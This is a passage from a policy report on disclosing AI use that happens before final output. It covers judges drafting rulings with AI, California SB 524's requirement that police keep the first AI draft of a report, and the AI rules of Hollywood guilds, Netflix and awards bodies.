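Wingate's correction was also incomplete, because the corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist. A news outlet had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the injunction he later issued and gave the case to another judge, though it imposed no sanction. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that Wingate had removed the original order from public view and that the appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state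 had filed a copy as an exhibit.

### If the text had been right

If the intern's cases had all been real and the quotations exact, the defendants' lawyers would have had no errors to write about, and Grassley would have had no reason to ask. Neals himself might never have found out about the AI use, because the intern had not told him.

The new safeguards would not change this. Printing every cited case shows whether it exists and supports the draft, but it can't turn up a case that the AI tool never returned. A second clerk might know of the missing case, and the losing side's lawyer might find it, but a party without a lawyer probably wouldn't. Grassley made a similar point in his floor speech, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. He said that both of the cases with errors involved parties with the money and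 legal talent to push back, and that with a poor or unrepresented party "the truth may never have come to light".

Lebovits (2026), a New York judge, writes in *AI and the Courts* that careful editing can make AI assistance impossible to identify from the finished ruling. He considers the best evidence to be records of the drafting process, such as clerks' emails, draft histories, file metadata and prompt logs. Nearly all of these records stay inside chambers.

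A ruling can also be accurate and still unfair to one side. Wingate's order said that the law had already led three colleges to cancel DEI programs, and nothing in the record supported this. If the claim had been true and Perplexity had found it in a news report, it would have passed a fact-check. But the state would have had no chance to dispute it, because neither side had put it before the court.

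At the hearing on Wingate's injunction, one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Nobody can know whether they swayed any single ruling, for the same reason that nobody can say what the ministry analyst would have written without her summary, but sending the case to a new judge made the answer less important.

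### How many judges use AI?

The best figures on federal judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey in the Sedona Conference Journal. In December 2025 the researchers emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in the types of court they studied, and 112 replied (22.3 percent). More than 60 percent of those who replied had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily.

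The judges who replied may differ from those who did not. If none of the 390 who did not reply used AI, 14 percent of the sample would be users, and if all of them did, 91 percent would be. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more willing to answer, and judges who would rather not reveal their use may have been less willing. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about them as a group.

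Judges mostly reported using AI for work that leaves no AI text in a ruling. Thirty percent used it for legal research and 15.5 percent to review documents, for example by asking questions about them. Only 1.8 percent, or two judges, used it to draft orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases, and 2.7 percent used it to edit them. A rule that required disclosure only when a ruling contains AI-written text would therefore affect very few of these judges, even though an AI tool can leave something out during research or document review.

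The survey also shows that judges would find it hard to disclose accurately. Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool and then ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including three who used one every week. They may have thought they used it too little to count, or not thought of the AI features in a familiar research service as AI. Some don't know what their staff use, and one wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." Another reported that they don't use AI tools, but their spouse does and shares the research findings.

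Jaitley and colleagues think that judges are more likely to underreport their staff's use of AI than to overreport it. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibit AI in their chambers, and about a quarter have no official policy. A ban may make hidden use harder to discover, since a clerk who breaks the ban has more to lose by admitting it.

The figures are a year old. Wu (2026) reports in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that by April 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court was testing an AI tool built for judges by the company Learned Hand. The company said that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court were also using it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, told Wu that he uses AI to build timelines from the filings and suggest questions for lawyers, and that in areas of law he knows well he sometimes has it draft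 the ruling after he has decided the case.

### What the guidance requires

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. According to a letter to Grassley from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), judges and staff should check all AI output independently, should not delegate decisions to AI, and remain accountable for work done with its help. On disclosure, the guidance recommends only that they "consider whether the use of AI should be disclosed", and to whom. The letter mentions no duty to keep a record.

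The guidance was meant to be temporary, but national rules were slow to follow. "There are no standards right now," Rodriguez said in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. As of June 2026, each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

New York has stricter rules for its state judges, though none that Lebovits describes requires them to tell the parties about AI use. Under its Interim Policy of October 2025, judges and staff must complete training, use only approved tools and check AI-generated content against sources that don't use AI. The court system's preferred tool, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, logs prompts and responses and retains them for audit. Administrators may retrieve them for purposes that include disciplinary inquiries, so Lebovits advises judges to treat prompts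 as "institutional records, not private notes". Part 161, the state's court rule on AI in legal papers, took effect in June 2026 and covers only lawyers and parties. It doesn't require them to disclose AI use either, but it lets individual judges set their own rules, and several require disclosure.

California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) outlines a model policy that covers judges only for tasks "outside of their adjudicative role", which excludes writing rulings. Indiana has given its trial judges model policies to adapt to their own courts, according to the Indiana Court Times (2026). The judiciary's December 2023 guidance for England and Wales said that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

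### The case for silence and the case for notice

Judges have long kept their drafts and their clerks' memoranda confidential, so a judge can try out an argument and abandon it, or hear from a clerk that she is wrong, without the losing side quoting the exchange on appeal. Disclosing prompts would reveal at least as much, since a judge who asks a model for the best case against her view is putting her doubts in writing. The judge also signs the ruling and is responsible for it, whoever prepared the first draft. One judge in the survey took this view of AI in general: "I really don't care about the source, I care about the result being correct."

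There is also a practical objection to requiring notice. Neals pointed out that common research tools now contain AI that users cannot avoid, and his citation-checking software and Wingate's both use it. If every ruling had to carry a notice, the parties would soon learn nothing from it.

The main argument for disclosure is that parties can't contest reasoning if they don't know that a machine suggested it. This argument is fairly weak on questions of law, because the losing party can attack the ruling's stated reasons whatever their origin, and an appeals court will consider the question afresh. It is stronger on the facts and on matters of discretion, where appeals courts defer to the trial judge largely because she has heard the evidence and weighed it herself. If she relied on an AI summary of the testimony, there is less reason to defer to her, and without disclosure the losing party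 has no way of knowing that.

A second argument comes from New York's rules on judicial conduct. A judge may take advice on the law from a disinterested outside expert, but only after notifying the parties and giving them a chance to respond. She does not have to tell anyone when she consults court staff whose job is to help her decide cases. Lebovits notes that neither exception naturally fits an AI tool, which is neither a person nor court personnel. An official committee therefore warns New York judges against using AI to investigate facts or using AI output that would amount to improper outside information.

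Whether AI resembles the clerk or the expert seems to depend on what it adds to the case. A tool that arranges the parties' filings into a timeline does a clerk's work, and the parties can check the result against documents they already have. But a tool that searches the web can supply facts or arguments that neither side has seen. The case for notice is much stronger there, and requiring notice only for such material would avoid labeling every ruling. That rule would have covered the imagined news report about the three colleges, as long as the clerk told the judge where the claim came from.

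### Judge Schlegel's workflow

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, co-wrote *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for judges. His *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) sets out the procedure for his own chambers, which has ten phases and keeps AI out of the first. In that phase, the judge or staff read the briefs and the record, list the errors that the appealing party alleges, do preliminary research and decide the direction of the analysis.

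AI prepares a memorandum only after that, summarising the arguments and disputed facts without drawing conclusions. Staff then test the model's understanding of the case. The sample prompts cover the strongest argument for the lower court's ruling, the best counterargument, and facts that one party emphasises and the other ignores. Staff write down what the model got wrong. Once the court has taken a position, AI drafts the ruling based on reasons that the judge supplies, and helps to revise it. People then check every citation and compare every factual statement with the record. The last two phases are a monthly review of the AI's performance and a shared library of prompts that worked.

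The order of these steps addresses the influences that experiments have found. A judge who reads the record first is less exposed to omissions in the summary, and one who has already chosen a direction is less likely to adopt the model's. The check against the record would also have caught Wingate's missing witnesses and the claim about the three colleges. Schlegel's test prompts could still change a judge's mind, but a good clerk's objections can do that too.

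No phase in Schlegel's guide involves telling the parties that AI was used. Because he put the guide online, anyone can learn how he thinks chambers should use AI, which is more than most litigants know about their judge. But they still can't tell whether he used it in their case. A later reviewer couldn't easily tell from the records the guide recommends either, because the error notes and prompt library are meant to improve future work and don't document individual rulings.

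At the end of the first phase, the judge could also write a dated note of her provisional view and reasons, and keep it with the prompts and the AI's memorandum. If the final ruling differed from the note, she could see what had changed her mind and check that point against the record herself. This would take a few minutes per case, and the papers could stay as confidential as a clerk's memorandum. The note would do little about an intern who uses ChatGPT without telling anyone.

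## Why does California make police keep the first AI draft of a report?

Since 1 January 2026, California police departments that use AI to draft an officer's report from a body-camera recording have had to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. Senate Bill 524 (SB 524), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, created this requirement. American judges, by contrast, can usually discard an AI draft without telling anyone.

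Police reports matter a lot because people in the justice system often have little other information. The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, told legislators that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file cases. The law professor Ferguson notes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that more than 95 percent of US criminal cases end in plea bargains. A trial may therefore never test what the officer wrote.

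### From body camera to signed report

The best-known tool is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. It uses only the audio from a recording. When the officer stops recording, Axon's system uploads and transcribes the audio, and she can request a draft about five minutes later. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the next steps. The officer selects the recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of charge and whether anyone was arrested. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack. She can type or dictate these and her own notes, and the model writes a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words that includes them.

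The officer then edits the draft, which has bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information. She can't submit the report until she has dealt with them. Departments can switch on two more checks. One inserts absurd sentences that she must delete, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels. The other requires her to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Finally, she types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report and believes it matches her recollection. Each department can reword this statement.

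These checks are weak evidence of careful review. Axon counts moving words around as changing them, so an officer could reach the threshold by reordering paragraphs.

Some of the software's errors are easy to spot. In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the draft described the officer turning into a frog, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). An error about what a suspect meant is harder to catch. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asks whether the software might treat "yeah" as a confession when a suspect says it only to show that he is listening.

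### The missing draft

Axon's Draft One software did not save its drafts when EFF published an investigation of it in July 2025. If an officer pasted the narrative into her department's records system and closed the browser tab, the original draft was lost. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

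The software's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida put a notice in each such report and found more than 3,000 by searching for the product's name.

Axon says Draft One mirrors the way police have always written reports, in which only the final, approved version is saved, according to Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. An Axon employee added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every version. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, whereas Draft One combines a company's text with an officer's edits. That seems right, because an officer who leaves in the software's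 sentence may be adopting a claim she would never have made, rather than revising her own memory of an event.

### What SB 524 requires

SB 524 created section 13663 of the California Penal Code, which requires departments to have a policy for reports that AI generated fully or partly. Under the policy, each such report must name every AI program used and prominently carry the notice "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can go on each page or in the body of the text. The officer must also sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

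For as long as it keeps the report, the department must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio recordings, if any, were used for the report.

The section also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This matters in cross-examination, where lawyers often challenge witnesses with their own earlier words. If a draft says that a driver admitted he had been drinking, and the officer corrects it to say that he didn't answer, the defense can't present the draft as the officer's first account, though a lawyer could presumably still ask why the officer changed it.

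The defense lawyer would first have to get the draft, and section 13663 has no rule on who may see it. Prosecutors must hand over evidence that favors the accused, which would cover some drafts. California prosecutors must also hand over relevant statements by the witnesses they plan to call, but they could argue that a draft is exempt because the law declares that it is not the officer's statement. Ferguson lists the disclosure of audit logs to the defense as an open question.

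### All drafts, or only the first?

Lawyers have given police departments conflicting summaries of SB 524. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) advises that departments must keep all drafts and that the audit trail must identify who made edits. AW Attorneys' *SB 524* mentions only the initial draft. The statute supports AW Attorneys' reading. It requires departments to keep "the first draft created", which it defines as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". It does not require anyone to log edits.

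LCW's version matches the bill that Senator Jesse Arreguín introduced in February 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), which was much stricter about records:

| | Bill as introduced | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts to keep | All drafts before the final report | The first AI draft |
| Changes to the draft | The program must keep all of them | No duty to keep them |
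| Audit trail | AI user, anyone who made changes, video | AI user, video and audio |
| Notice | On each page | On each page or within the text |
| Officer's signature | Not required | Required |

The version of 26 March still had the stricter wording. By 25 June the bill covered only the first draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) shows, and it no longer required the audit trail to identify editors. But the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), a September analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, still reprinted arguments from both sides that described the older text, which may explain some of the confusion.

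The amendments also made it less clear whether the notice applies when no AI text survives. The original bill covered reports that AI had generated "in a draft, interim, or final form", so an officer who rewrote the AI's draft in her own words would have had to disclose it. Under the final wording, she could argue that AI generated no part of her report. The report might then not mention the AI draft, but her department would probably still have to keep it, since she used AI to create the report and the law requires an audit trail whenever a department uses AI to generate a first draft.

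The law also defines AI narrowly, as systems that write report narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. This excludes spell-checkers and seems to exclude tools that only answer questions about a case. Code Four, which makes a competitor to Draft One, also sells a product that lets detectives ask questions about body-camera footage, phone data and case files. An answer from that product could point a detective towards one suspect, and SB 524 would not require a record of it.

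### What the first draft is for

Even when a defense lawyer has the footage to check the report against, the first draft helps show where a detail came from, especially one the microphone could not pick up. Suppose a signed report says that a man made a threatening gesture. If the gesture is missing from the first draft, the officer added it. If it is there, either someone described it to the software or the software inferred it from the sound.

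The recording would normally settle this, but the officer may have typed the gesture into her notes before she generated the draft. A draft that counts as the AI's work under section 13663 can therefore contain the officer's claims. Axon does not store the notes, and its logs show only whether she supplied any. Departments would have to keep the notes as well to tell her claims from the AI's.

Before the bill passed, EFF also argued that without a saved draft, an officer could too easily shift blame by saying, "I didn't lie in my police report, the AI wrote that part." The officer's signature partly addresses this, because it vouches for every fact in the report, including those the AI wrote. But lying is usually punished more harshly than careless review, and the draft helps show which one happened. It can also protect an honest officer by showing that a false claim came from the software.

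The main police opponent was the Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), a police union lobbying group. It argued that a notice on every page would stigmatize officers' work and help defense lawyers attack it, even if the AI had only corrected grammar. It also objected to storage and training costs, and feared that a mistake in the paperwork could look like falsification.

The stigma argument has some force against a notice alone, since a jury would learn from it that AI was involved but not what it did. With the first draft, the officer can show what she corrected. The cost argument is weaker, because legislative staff thought that roughly 600 agencies might together spend more than $150,000, or about $250 each if the total is close to that. PORAC's president, Brian Marvel, called the final, amended version "significantly narrowed" in KVPR's *New state law requires additional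 safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) lists only two sheriffs' offices as opponents at the final vote.

Supporters of the bill made a mistake about cost too. The public defenders told legislators that Draft One already had everything the bill required, but EFF had found that the software did not keep the first draft.

Kept drafts could also be useful outside individual cases. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) argues that a company selling both report-writing software and other police technology has an interest in how reports describe its products. It could train the software to omit those products or make them look good. Stanley warns about this incentive but does not show that any company has acted on it. One draft would be unlikely to reveal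 such a pattern, but an auditor might find it by comparing thousands of drafts with the footage.

### Time saved and quality

Departments mostly buy these tools to save time. Axon claims its AI can free up 25 percent of an officer's time, a figure that Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) criticizes. Code Four advertises a 65 percent cut in report-writing time.

By July 2025, the Assembly privacy committee knew of only one randomized trial of AI help with police reports, published in 2024 by Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, and his colleagues. Officers with AI help wrote their reports no faster than officers without it. The committee suggested that reviewing and editing a draft may take up the time it saves. The software has changed since then, so a new trial might have a different result.

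In May 2026, Adams and other colleagues studied the quality of AI-assisted reports. According to SmarterArticles, they gave 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 supervisors who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Twenty reports is a small sample, and a reviewer's rating is less reliable than a check against the footage. But the supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports involved AI. A supervisor who finds a report unconvincing would therefore need the notice to know that software might be the cause, and the first draft to check whether it was.

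### Since January 2026

When Newsom signed the bill, EFF pointed out that unless Axon changed Draft One, departments would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using the tool. Axon scheduled a feature for December 2025 that saves the draft before the officer edits it, but not the edited versions.

The feature is off by default, so a department that doesn't turn it on will break the law. A department can also set drafts to be deleted along with the footage they came from, which may happen years before it discards the report. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they keep reports longer than footage. Partly sealing a record can also erase the draft if it involves redacting the narrative.

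It is also unclear which draft police must keep when an officer rejects one and generates another. The law's phrase "first draft created" seems to mean the rejected one. Axon defines the original as the initial version the officer reviews before inserting it into the report, which could be either draft. The rejected draft may be more revealing, since the officer presumably saw something wrong with it.

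Fresno's police department told KVPR in October 2025 that Draft One already produced the required audit trail and that the department was working with Axon on storing first drafts. It is hard to know how many other departments have complied, because section 13663 sets no penalty and requires no reporting.

Utah was the first state to pass a law on AI-assisted police reports. According to EFF's summary, the law requires a disclaimer on these reports and requires officers to certify that they checked them for accuracy. A defendant there can therefore learn that AI was involved but has no guarantee that a draft exists. In August 2026, police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI for writing reports or reviewing evidence, but the state had no law requiring them to disclose its use or keep drafts. Some prosecutors have made their own rules. Those in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle,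 refuse any police narrative written with AI help.

No reported case yet seems to have depended on a draft kept under SB 524. The closest dispute is in Arizona, where a court commissioner found too little information about AI's role in a domestic violence arrest and a drunk-driving case, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reports that the county's prosecutors responded in November by emailing police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives. The prosecutors also proposed wording for the notice. With a better notice, a commissioner would know that an officer had used AI, but would still need the first draft to see which of the officer's claims came from the software.

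## How do film guilds, studios and awards bodies treat AI used before the final cut?

In Hollywood, a writer's pay and credit depend partly on who wrote the first draft. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, therefore won a disclosure rule in the contract that ended its 2023 strike. A company must tell a writer if any material it gives her is wholly or partly AI-generated, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the WGA's page of advice for members. The contract does not require anyone to tell the audience.

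### A "rewrite" of an AI screenplay

Suppose a studio has a model write a thriller and hires a writer to rewrite it. Writers earn less for a rewrite than for a first screenplay, so the studio would save money if the model's draft counted as the first one. The contract, WGA (2023), contains an example almost identical to this. The studio must pay the writer at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus an additional sum for writers who start without assigned material. If the studio then hires a second writer to rewrite her version, it owes him only the rewrite minimum, and her script counts when the credits are decided.

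The AI draft also doesn't count as source material, the category for works that a film adapts, such as a novel. The studio can't use the draft to deny the writer "separated rights", which original writers keep in their stories and which can earn them payments for sequels.

A television writer whose episode was based on source material used to receive about two-thirds of the full residual, the payment for reusing the episode, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. For a one-hour episode on Netflix or another of the biggest streaming services, that would be $23,216 instead of $33,514 in the first year. The 2026 contract pays these writers the full amount as long as nobody else has a story credit, so the rule about AI drafts now protects less money, though it still protects the credit.

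The writer can claim all of this only if she knows a model wrote the draft. If the studio passed it off as the work of an earlier human writer, she would have no reason to question a rewrite fee. The rule covers only material that nobody has "previously published or exploited", so a studio might try to publish an AI story first and then assign it as a published work. The companies promised not to publish AI writing for that purpose.

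The audience learns nothing from any of this. The film credits the writer as if she had started from a blank page, even if her thriller follows the model's plot scene by scene. The experiments on anchoring suggest that she may well stay close to that plot. This pretense is sensible for settling pay, but crediting the draft as a source would better inform the audience about how the film was made.

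### What the writers' rule leaves out

The wording of the 2023 Hollywood writers' agreement is narrower than the guild's summary of it. The clause, reprinted in full in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), requires the company to disclose when it gives a writer text produced by generative AI and instructs her to use it as the basis for her own writing.

WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, interprets the duty to disclose broadly and advises that it includes AI-generated notes, the comments that executives send on a draft. That is plausible if an executive forwards a model's notes and tells the writer to follow them. But an executive who reads the notes and then makes the same points in a meeting has given the writer no AI-generated text. The writer might cut a character because a model called him unlikeable, and the executive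 would not have to tell her that AI was involved.

A second gap concerns scripts that writers prepare with AI. If the company consents, the contract treats such a script as the writer's own work and "not material 'produced' by GAI" (generative AI). If the company then gives the script to a second writer, the clause doesn't seem to entitle the second writer to know that a model wrote some of it. The guild's summary, which also covers material that includes AI text, suggests that the second writer should be told. An arbitrator would probably have to settle the point.

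Writers have more obligations to the company on AI than it has to them. They must get its consent, which it can refuse, before using generative AI, and must follow its policies on matters such as privacy and copyright. The company can't require writers to use a program that writes script material, but it can require them to use one that checks for plagiarism.

The consent rule applies however minor the use of AI, and whether or not any AI text survives. A writer who asks ChatGPT what is wrong with her second act, then fixes it herself, has used generative AI and needed permission. The writer's duty therefore covers any use of AI in the writing process, whereas the company's applies only when it hands over AI text. Probably few writers ask permission for a question like that.

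The guild also advises writers to refuse if a company asks to have AI transcribe a pitch meeting, because the transcript amounts to free written material that the company keeps.

The 2026 contract, WGA (2026), runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps all of the 2023 protections, including the guild's right to meet with each company at least twice a year, on request, about its current and planned use of AI. Companies must now also notify the guild in writing when they license scripts for money to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including any payment to writers.

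The new duty to send a notice applies only when the buyer is an unaffiliated company and the system is open to the public. A studio that trained an in-house model on its own scripts would not have to send one, even if its executives then used the model to judge new scripts.

### Directors

Directors have broader rights to hear about AI used during production. According to a summary by the Directors Guild of America (DGA), its 2023 contract bars employers from using generative AI "in connection with the creative elements" of a picture without consulting the director. The guild's *Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) lists the script, casting, locations and set design among those elements. So if a studio uses AI images to plan a set that carpenters then build by hand, it should still consult the director.

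Consulting is not the same as asking permission. The employer must consider the director's advice in good faith but can overrule it.

The 2026 contract, which members ratified in June (DGA, 2026), requires earlier disclosure. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reports that studios must tell directors during job negotiations whether and how a project will use AI. This is probably the most useful time to disclose it, because a director who objects can still turn the job down. The contract also gives directors control over AI-generated footage. *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), the guild's summary of the change for television directors, states the principle as "footage is footage", whether it comes from a camera or a computer.

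Disclosure rules are harder to apply to AI use from before the director joins. The 2023 agreement already required employers to tell a director about all existing creative commitments. These would include a studio's decision to keep a monster that a model designed, but not obviously a model's advice that led the studio to choose the script.

### Actors

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has the most detailed AI terms of the three, and most of them concern what appears on screen. Its members approved the 2026 agreement with 91.4 percent in favour, according to Screen Daily. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) summarises the terms.

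A "Synthetic" is a figure that generative AI creates for a role with no human performer. It looks like a real person but doesn't resemble anyone identifiable. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain over it. Producers have also agreed that they do not intend to use one in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica, a computer-generated version of a real actor's voice or likeness.

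The SAG-AFTRA contract does not define "significant additional value", insiders told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*). Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects notice, bargaining and possibly arbitration to take about a month, and hopes the delay and uncertain outcome will deter producers. Studios had rejected a simpler deterrent, the "Tilly Tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood. It would have required a producer to pay into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role.

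Producers can now build a digital replica from the footage they shot for the film, so an actor who was never scanned may not know that a replica could exist. The 2026 agreement clarifies that these replicas carry the same protections as those made from scans. A producer that asks to scan an actor must have a business reason that it can state, but it doesn't have to give the reason unless the actor asks.

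Producers may use a replica to alter a performance without further consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Previously, a producer could have written a new script after filming and argued that the altered scene matched it. Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day she performed the scene.

Producers may use audition recordings only for casting, which should prevent them from building a replica from an actor's self-taped audition. But using software to rank 500 auditions is arguably still casting, and the agents' summary lists no duty to tell actors about it.

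| Contract | Who must tell whom | Trigger | Covers AI material that never reaches the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Company tells the writer | Company gives her AI text as the basis for a script | Yes, if she received the text |
| Writers | Writer asks the company for consent | Any use of generative AI | Yes |
| Directors | Company consults the director and, since 2026, tells her during hiring | AI used on creative elements | Yes |
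| Actors | Producer notifies the union | A synthetic performer in a human role | Mostly not |

Studios now also notify all three unions when they license members' work to train commercial AI systems, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. The studios would not agree to share the licensing revenue.

### Temporary material at Netflix

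Netflix has its own rules for the production companies and contractors that make its programmes. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes them at length. Partners must report any intended use of generative AI to their contact at Netflix. What happens next depends on five conditions:

- The output does not copy identifiable features of material that someone else owns.
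- The tool does not store, reuse or train on the production's data.
- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and "not part of the final deliverables".
- Nobody uses AI to replace performances or union work without consent.

If a partner can confirm that it meets all five of Netflix's conditions, telling its Netflix contact may be enough. If not, the partner must ask for more guidance and may need written approval. Approval is required when the output includes final deliverables, an actor's likeness, personal data or other people's intellectual property. Netflix's reporting rule therefore depends on the use of AI in the process, while its approval rule depends largely on the output.

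If the designers of a Netflix series generate 40 images of a fishing village to agree on its look, then draw the plans themselves, and carpenters build the village, the designers must report the AI use but probably won't need a legal review. If one of the images ends up in a frame on a cottage wall, it needs written approval because it appears in the final programme.

The village may still need approval, because Netflix also forbids partners to use AI to generate main characters, key visual elements or central fictional settings without written permission. It is unclear whether a setting counts as "generated" if a model supplied its look but people drew and built everything the viewer sees, so a careful designer would ask Netflix.

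Netflix's lighter treatment of temporary images makes sense for managing legal risk, but it doesn't reflect how much those images can influence the finished work. In the Midjourney experiment described earlier, people often imitated elements of the AI images they saw, and a designer can base a village's harbour and rooflines on an AI image that is later discarded.

Netflix bars partners from entering unreleased scripts or personal details of the cast into AI tools without explicit approval. If a tool's provider can store this material or train on it, entering it does the harm, even if nobody uses the output.

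### The copyright form

One reason for Netflix to care so much about final deliverables is that US copyright protects only what humans create. Since March 2023 the US Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose AI-generated content in a work they register and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They should leave any AI content that is more than trivial out of the claim. An applicant who knowingly hides AI content risks losing the registration, which American owners generally need before they can sue for copying.

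This rule covers only what appears in the finished work. The 40 village images do not appear in the registered series, so the studio has nothing to disclose about them. It would have to disclose an AI-generated crowd scene that did appear. To fill in the form truthfully, the studio has to know which AI material is in the final cut, and its partners' reports are an obvious way to find out.

Hand-copied images are the awkward case because an artist who traces a generated monster line by line keeps most of its appearance but none of the model's file. A defendant accused of copying the monster could argue that the artist created only her small changes and that nobody owns the rest.

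The writers' contract and the copyright form can also classify the same page in opposite ways. If a writer uses AI with the studio's consent, the contract treats the whole script as her literary material. The Copyright Office isn't bound by that agreement, so the studio may still have to exclude the passages the model wrote from its copyright claim. This is why the contract lets companies refuse AI use that could endanger copyright. A writer who hides her AI use may also cause the studio to unknowingly file a false form.

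### Awards

Awards bodies have less power than studios, but they can require entrants to answer questions. For their 2027 awards, the Golden Globes ask about generative AI used anywhere in a production, so the question would cover the fishing village. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, instead reserves the right to ask for more information.

Whether an awards body asks every entrant about AI probably matters as much as whether a journal asks every author. An Oscar entrant can say nothing about AI until the Academy asks, and the Academy would need some reason to suspect AI before asking. A village set built by carpenters would give it no such reason, even if AI had helped design the set.

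The person filling in the Golden Globes form may not know the answer to its question about AI. A film employs hundreds of people, many of them at outside companies, and the producer may never hear that a storyboard artist tried out compositions with an AI model. Medical journals have the same problem with papers with nine authors. A producer who had already collected reports of AI use from every contractor, as Netflix requires, could answer much more reliably.

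### Clair Obscur: Expedition 33

The Indie Game Awards, for independently made video games, excluded any game whose developers had used generative AI during development, however little they had used. In December 2025 they gave two prizes, including Game of the Year, to *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, but withdrew both within days. The organisers said that a Sandfall representative had agreed, when submitting the game, that the studio had used no generative AI in development, and that the studio had since confirmed it had.

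Sandfall had used AI images as placeholders for artists' work. Some were accidentally left in the game when it went on sale in April 2025, and the studio soon replaced them in an update. The case isn't a clean test of a rule about hidden use, because an output-based rule would also have applied to the game at launch.

The images were gone by the time of the awards, though, so judges looking only at the current version would have found nothing to disclose. The two versions of Valve's Steam rule described earlier would also have applied differently. The narrower version, limited to what players consume, would have covered the placeholders at launch but probably not after the update. The older version, which includes AI used during development, would cover the game permanently.

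If Sandfall had replaced every placeholder before launch, the game would still have been ineligible for the Indie Game Awards, but players would have had no image to cite as evidence. In a case like that, the organizers can enforce their rule only if someone at the studio discloses the use, so a studio that did the same thing and kept quiet would keep its prizes.

The rule can still serve a purpose other than informing people about the finished game. The organisers may have wanted to reward studios that pay artists for rough work as well as finished work, or to reject tools trained on artists' pictures without permission. Both aims depend on whether a studio used AI at any stage, so a rule covering only the final version would miss relevant uses.

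The severity of the penalty is harder to defend. The studio received the same penalty for a few temporary images as it would have for a game full of AI art. This gives studios that used only a little AI a strong reason to hide it, in addition to the loss of trust that people who disclose AI use already face. The organisers would probably have learned more by asking entrants what they had used AI for and letting the jury weigh the answer. They could still have disqualified anyone who lied.

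### How would anyone find out?

Most of these bodies depend on the honesty of the people they regulate, but they don't all start with the same evidence.

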